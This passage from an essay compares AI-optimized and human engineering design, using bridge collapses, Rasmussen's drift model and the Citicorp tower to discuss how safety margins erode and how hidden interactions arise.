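If an optimized part failed, the accident report might not link the failure to optimization. It might identify a cracked bracket, for example, without mentioning how its designer chose the shape. To count the case as evidence that optimized designs contain more hidden interactions, an investigator would have to show that the cause was an interaction and not just a part that was too thin. They would also need a reason to think a human design for the same job would have avoided the failure, which is particularly hard to establish because companies rarely build both versions.

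A record with no failures would also be weak evidence of safety. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence). For example, if 1,000 optimized brackets each worked for five years without failing, a total of 5,000 years of service, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure per 1,700 years of service.

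Some uses require far more reliability than that. Downer gives the US standard for a safety-critical airliner part as no more than one failure in a billion hours of use. To demonstrate this from service records alone, the 1,000 brackets would have to work continuously for more than 340 years without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions the brackets had met. Before 1982, the Boeing 747's four engines had no recorded simultaneous failure, but that record was little evidence of how they would perform in volcanic ash.

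## Whether human designers keep margins and modules better

Human designers also remove spare strength over time, as they have with bridges. In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, they found a pattern in the most prominent bridge collapses. Engineers built a type of bridge successfully for years and kept making it longer or lighter, until an effect that had been too small to matter brought one down.

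| Bridge | Year | Type | What designers underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Beams twisting sideways under load |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | Force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of members in compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | Motion of the deck in wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling caused by small flaws and welding stresses |

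Successful bridges give designers little warning that a longer one will fail. Suppose an effect uses 2 percent of a bridge's strength at a span of 100 meters and grows with the cube of the span. It uses 16 percent at 200 meters and 54 percent at 300, so every bridge up to that length stands. At 400 meters it uses 128 percent, and the bridge falls.

Engineers can abandon a safety margin because it has worked, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied suspension bridges that the wind destroyed, so he stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal cables. Later engineers rarely saw wind damage and stopped worrying about it. Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering failures, explains in American Scientist (2004) that they considered Roebling's diagonal cables redundant. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared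 with 31,000 for the much wider George Washington Bridge. It collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. Investigators concluded that the designers had followed accepted practice, and the replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

A run of successes can mislead inspectors too. The official who passed the Dee Bridge disliked its iron ties but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to work. The ties added compression and bending to the beams, although engineers thought they provided reserve strength.

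#### The thirty-year interval

These collapses came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but they offered the interval for discussion, not as a serious finding.

The case for a regular interval is weak because it rests on a few collapses picked from 143 accidents, and most bridges fail for other reasons. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study of 503 US bridge failures. Floods caused 75 of the 112 failures in 1993.

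The interval has also done poorly as a forecast. In 1993, Petroski named the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers, as the type most likely to fail around 2000, but none did. He then counted two footbridges that swayed alarmingly when they opened, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, though neither collapsed. After a highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded that bridge because its connecting plates were simply too small. With rules this flexible about which events and dates count, almost any decade would contain a match.

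The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism than for the interval. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had safely ignored this force on shorter, stiffer bridges. These two bridges naturally swayed sideways at close to the rate of the push. Once the deck moved, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, and it still swayed on opening day. In two years, human designers twice missed this hidden interaction between a structure and its users.

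### Drift toward the boundary

Organizations can lose a safety margin through ordinary work, without anyone deciding to remove it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described an organization's daily work as movement within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and operation is unsafe if it crosses the third.

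Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work toward the limit of safe operation. People also vary how they do things from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. This resembles numerical optimization, except that an optimizer's limits are written down, while an organization may discover its safety limit only by crossing it.

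Backups can make this drift hard to notice. Suppose a plant has an accident only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails 1 percent of the time. The risk is then one in a million each time they are needed. If someone switches off one safeguard to save time, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. The plant may still run for years without an accident, so each person's shortcut looks harmless.

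Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had made decisions about truck loads, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and docking procedures. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions combined to make the ship unsafe.

He doubted that larger margins alone would help, because people adapt to them and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let staff practice working near it. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. This is an argument for optimizing against written limits. A program won't gradually relax a safety factor of 1.5, but the managers who set it still can.

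Rasmussen's model describes how organizations drift but doesn't predict how fast. He drew his evidence largely from accident investigations, which provide little evidence about companies that faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

### The Citicorp tower

The Citicorp tower in New York shows how several reasonable design decisions can combine into a danger that nobody sees. The 59-story building opened in 1977 on four columns. Because a church occupied one corner of the site, the engineer William LeMessurier put one column at the middle of each side instead of at each corner. V-shaped steel braces carried the wind loads to the columns.

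In 1978, after a student asked about the columns, LeMessurier calculated how winds striking the tower diagonally would affect it. The city's building code required a check only for winds perpendicular to a face. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, reports that diagonal winds raised the force in half of the braces by 40 percent. The braces themselves could withstand this, but LeMessurier had recently learned that the steel contractor had joined them with bolts instead of the welds he had specified. His New York office had approved the change in 1974 because welds cost more and seemed stronger than necessary.

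A 40 percent increase in the braces meant a 160 percent increase at the bolts. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts have to hold only the difference. The reported percentages fit a joint where the weight cancels three quarters of the pull:

| Wind | Pull from wind | Push from weight | Force on bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 100 | 75 | 25 |
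| Diagonal | 140 | 75 | 65 |

The standard formula for joints in columns included a safety margin for this reason, but LeMessurier's team had classified the braces as trusses, which were exempt. He concluded that each joint needed 14 bolts and had four, according to Holland (2025), in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*. A failure at the weakest joint, on the 30th floor, would have brought down the whole tower. LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to cause this would come once every 55 years, or once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the machine that damped the building's swaying. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night.

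ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* partly blames the separation between designers and builders. The joint's strength depended on the layout of the braces, the direction of the wind and the weight of the building, even though the joint looked like a module that one team could change without telling the others.

#### Doubts about the danger

Later research casts doubt on whether diagonal winds were the problem. Park, Duthinh and colleagues simulated a similar tower using modern wind-tunnel data in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019). The braces they checked used 72 to 82 percent of their capacity in perpendicular winds, but only 53 to 61 percent in diagonal winds.

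In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh argues that LeMessurier split a diagonal wind into loads on two faces and added them as if both were steady and peaked at the same time, which real gusts don't do. In *Blown Away*, written for NIST, the US standards agency, Duthinh concludes that if the tower was safe in winds perpendicular to its faces, it was also safe in diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded.

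Park and colleagues had no complete blueprints and chose the sizes of the steel members themselves, so they didn't test the actual bolts. Leaving out the safety margin would have weakened the joints in any wind, so the repairs may have been justified for a different reason from the one LeMessurier gave. Engineers Ireland reports that some of his close collaborators believed the tower had other defects.

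The tower was at least easy for outsiders to question. Diane Hartley, a Princeton undergraduate, obtained drawings from LeMessurier's firm and calculated that diagonal winds produced 42 percent more stress. An engineer there persuaded her that she was wrong. She could do the calculation because each brace had a clear purpose, which wouldn't be true of a tower with a frame like the branching bracket. But more than forty years later, engineers still disagree about whether the tower contained a dangerous interaction, even though its design is famous and fairly readable.

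### Margins as allowances for ignorance

A margin covers what designers don't know, so learning more can justify a smaller one. New York's 1970 code gave designers four wind pressures, one for each range of heights. Park and colleagues used 15 million readings for each wind direction, from 500 sensors sampled 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. A current US standard lets designers count each of two simultaneous wind loads at 75 percent, because the peaks rarely coincide. This reduction is reasonable because it rests on measurements of whether they do.

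The danger is cutting the margin by more than the new knowledge supports. Suppose a safety factor of 1.5 contains an allowance of 10 percent for variation in the steel, 20 percent for errors in the wind calculation, and about 14 percent for anything nobody thought of (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.14 ≈ 1.5). If better tests reduce the wind error to 5 percent, the factor can fall to about 1.31. A designer who counts only the known uncertainties would cut it to 1.16 and lose the allowance for surprises. This mistake is easy to make because, in practice, nobody records a safety factor as separate allowances.

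The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), a review of a book by the engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes Scheer's judgment that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any modern structural failure. The causes were possibilities nobody had considered, or recklessness. Better analysis therefore justifies a smaller margin mainly for familiar designs in familiar conditions. When a design is much longer, lighter or more unusual than earlier ones, engineers have a reason to keep the margin even if their calculations have improved.

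But keeping every margin forever would be wasteful. In a 2006 article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski cites the view that if structures never failed, engineers would be spending too much on caution.

### AI and human designers compared

The bridges and the tower show that people remove margins and create hidden interactions even without AI. AI design differs from human design in degree on at least five points, some of which favor human designers and some AI.

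#### Strength of optimization

Within a single project, numerical search removes safety margins that aren't written into the requirements more thoroughly than people do, and the satellite study described earlier is fairly direct evidence of how much it removes. But the AI-designed wind turbine foundation used only 8.1 percent less steel per megawatt than the human-designed one, and suspension bridge designers removed far more than that over several decades. Human designers may reach a similar point more slowly. Language-model agents are under less direct pressure to remove anything, and in software they tend to leave clutter behind.

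#### Number of candidates

A program can try thousands of designs in a night, which makes it more likely than a human designer to choose one that performs better in simulation than it would in reality (the optimizer's curse). It can also jump straight to an unfamiliar design. If bridge builders lengthen spans by 10 percent at a time, they need eight bridges to double the span, and each bridge is a full-scale test. Several suspension bridges moved unexpectedly in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell, although engineers didn't make good use of these warnings. If a program goes directly to the longest span, there are no earlier bridges to provide such warnings. But the same computing power can also test one design against thousands of kinds of damage, as in fail-safe topology optimization, so AI has the advantage when someone uses the extra trials to look for failures.

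#### Unwritten professional habits

Human designers have an advantage in their habits, which a numerical optimizer lacks. Rasmussen noted that the criteria people use at work are often implicit and hard to state, which makes them hard to write into a constraint. But habits survive only while people remember or respect the reasons for them. Designers dropped Roebling's cables within a few decades, and the Citicorp welds were dropped before the tower was finished.

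Language-model agents learn some habits from text and might preserve ones that working engineers have forgotten. They could also miss what the profession's texts leave out. LeMessurier wrote in his report on the tower that books and classes generally didn't discuss diagonal winds on ordinary rectangular buildings, so a model trained on those books would probably not have checked for them. The comparisons of agent-written and human code suggest that agents imitate the form of good practice more reliably than they maintain it, but results from software may not apply to buildings.

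#### Speed of correction

AI can produce a new design quickly once engineers know what went wrong, as in the example of the missing crash structure. But redesign often isn't the slowest step. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. The Citicorp story stayed out of the press until 1995, so for 17 years most engineers couldn't learn from it. A company that runs a shared design program could add a new check for all its users at once, which is an advantage if the company hears about the failure.

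Products already in use are harder to correct. London's Millennium Bridge, for example, was closed for about 20 months before it reopened in February 2002. Chips are harder still because nobody can change the transistors after manufacture, as the Cambridge computer engineer Simon Moore points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*. Moore estimates that verification already takes more than half the effort for many chips, so much of the work remains even if design gets faster.

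#### Spread of one flaw

Shared AI tools could put the same mistake into many products. Domenec Forte, an engineering professor at the University of Florida, told Tom's Hardware that AI could spread a copied design across thousands of chips before anyone noticed. He was talking about patents, but a technical flaw could spread the same way. He also said that AI "mostly amplifies existing problems", and human bridge designers have shared mistakes without it. Firth, in *Learning from history*, recalls that many designers had taken up the steel box girder before the 1970 collapses, which killed 35 people at West Gate and four at Milford Haven. The London and Paris footbridges looked nothing alike, but their designers made the same wrong assumption about walkers.

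Suppose a design team has a 5 percent chance of overlooking a certain hazard, and an industry makes 100 products. If ten independent teams design ten products each, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one team overlooks the hazard, but almost no chance that all of them do. If one AI system with the same 5 percent chance designs everything, there is a 95 percent chance that no product has the flaw and a 5 percent chance that all 100 do. The average number of flawed products is five in both cases, but if the single system makes the mistake, there are no unaffected products to use while engineers make repairs. Human teams share textbooks and codes, so the real difference is smaller.

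### Commercial pressure and the cost of a redesign

Some of this history suggests that commercial pressure erodes safety margins whether a person or an AI does the designing. Aldrich (1999) traces bridge accidents on early American railroads partly to expensive capital and light traffic, which led companies to build cheaply. The steel contractor for the Citicorp tower proposed bolts because welding took more labor. On this view, a company that wants a cheaper product will find a way to remove the margin, and regulating AI would not address the cause.

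The reply is that companies wanted profit just as much before AI, but labor costs limited how much unwritten margin was worth removing. Suppose that margin consists of $100,000 worth of surplus material, and each round of redesign removes half of what remains. If a round takes $20,000 of engineers' time, the first two rounds are worth doing because they save $50,000 and $25,000. The third would save only $12,500, so the company stops with a quarter of the surplus left. If AI cuts the cost of a round to $100, the company continues for nine rounds and leaves only about $200 worth.

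This effect should be largest for things made in small numbers. Saving ten cents on a part that a factory makes a million times saves $100,000, so car makers could already afford to optimize heavily. A footbridge or a one-off bracket rarely justified so much work, and its surplus often remained because nobody had time to remove it.

Cheaper labor also makes checking cheaper, and a company could spend part of the saving on simulating broken members, unusual winds or crowds of pedestrians. But using less material lowers the next invoice, while the benefit of an extra check may never be visible, so companies are less likely to pay for one unless a customer, insurer or regulator asks.
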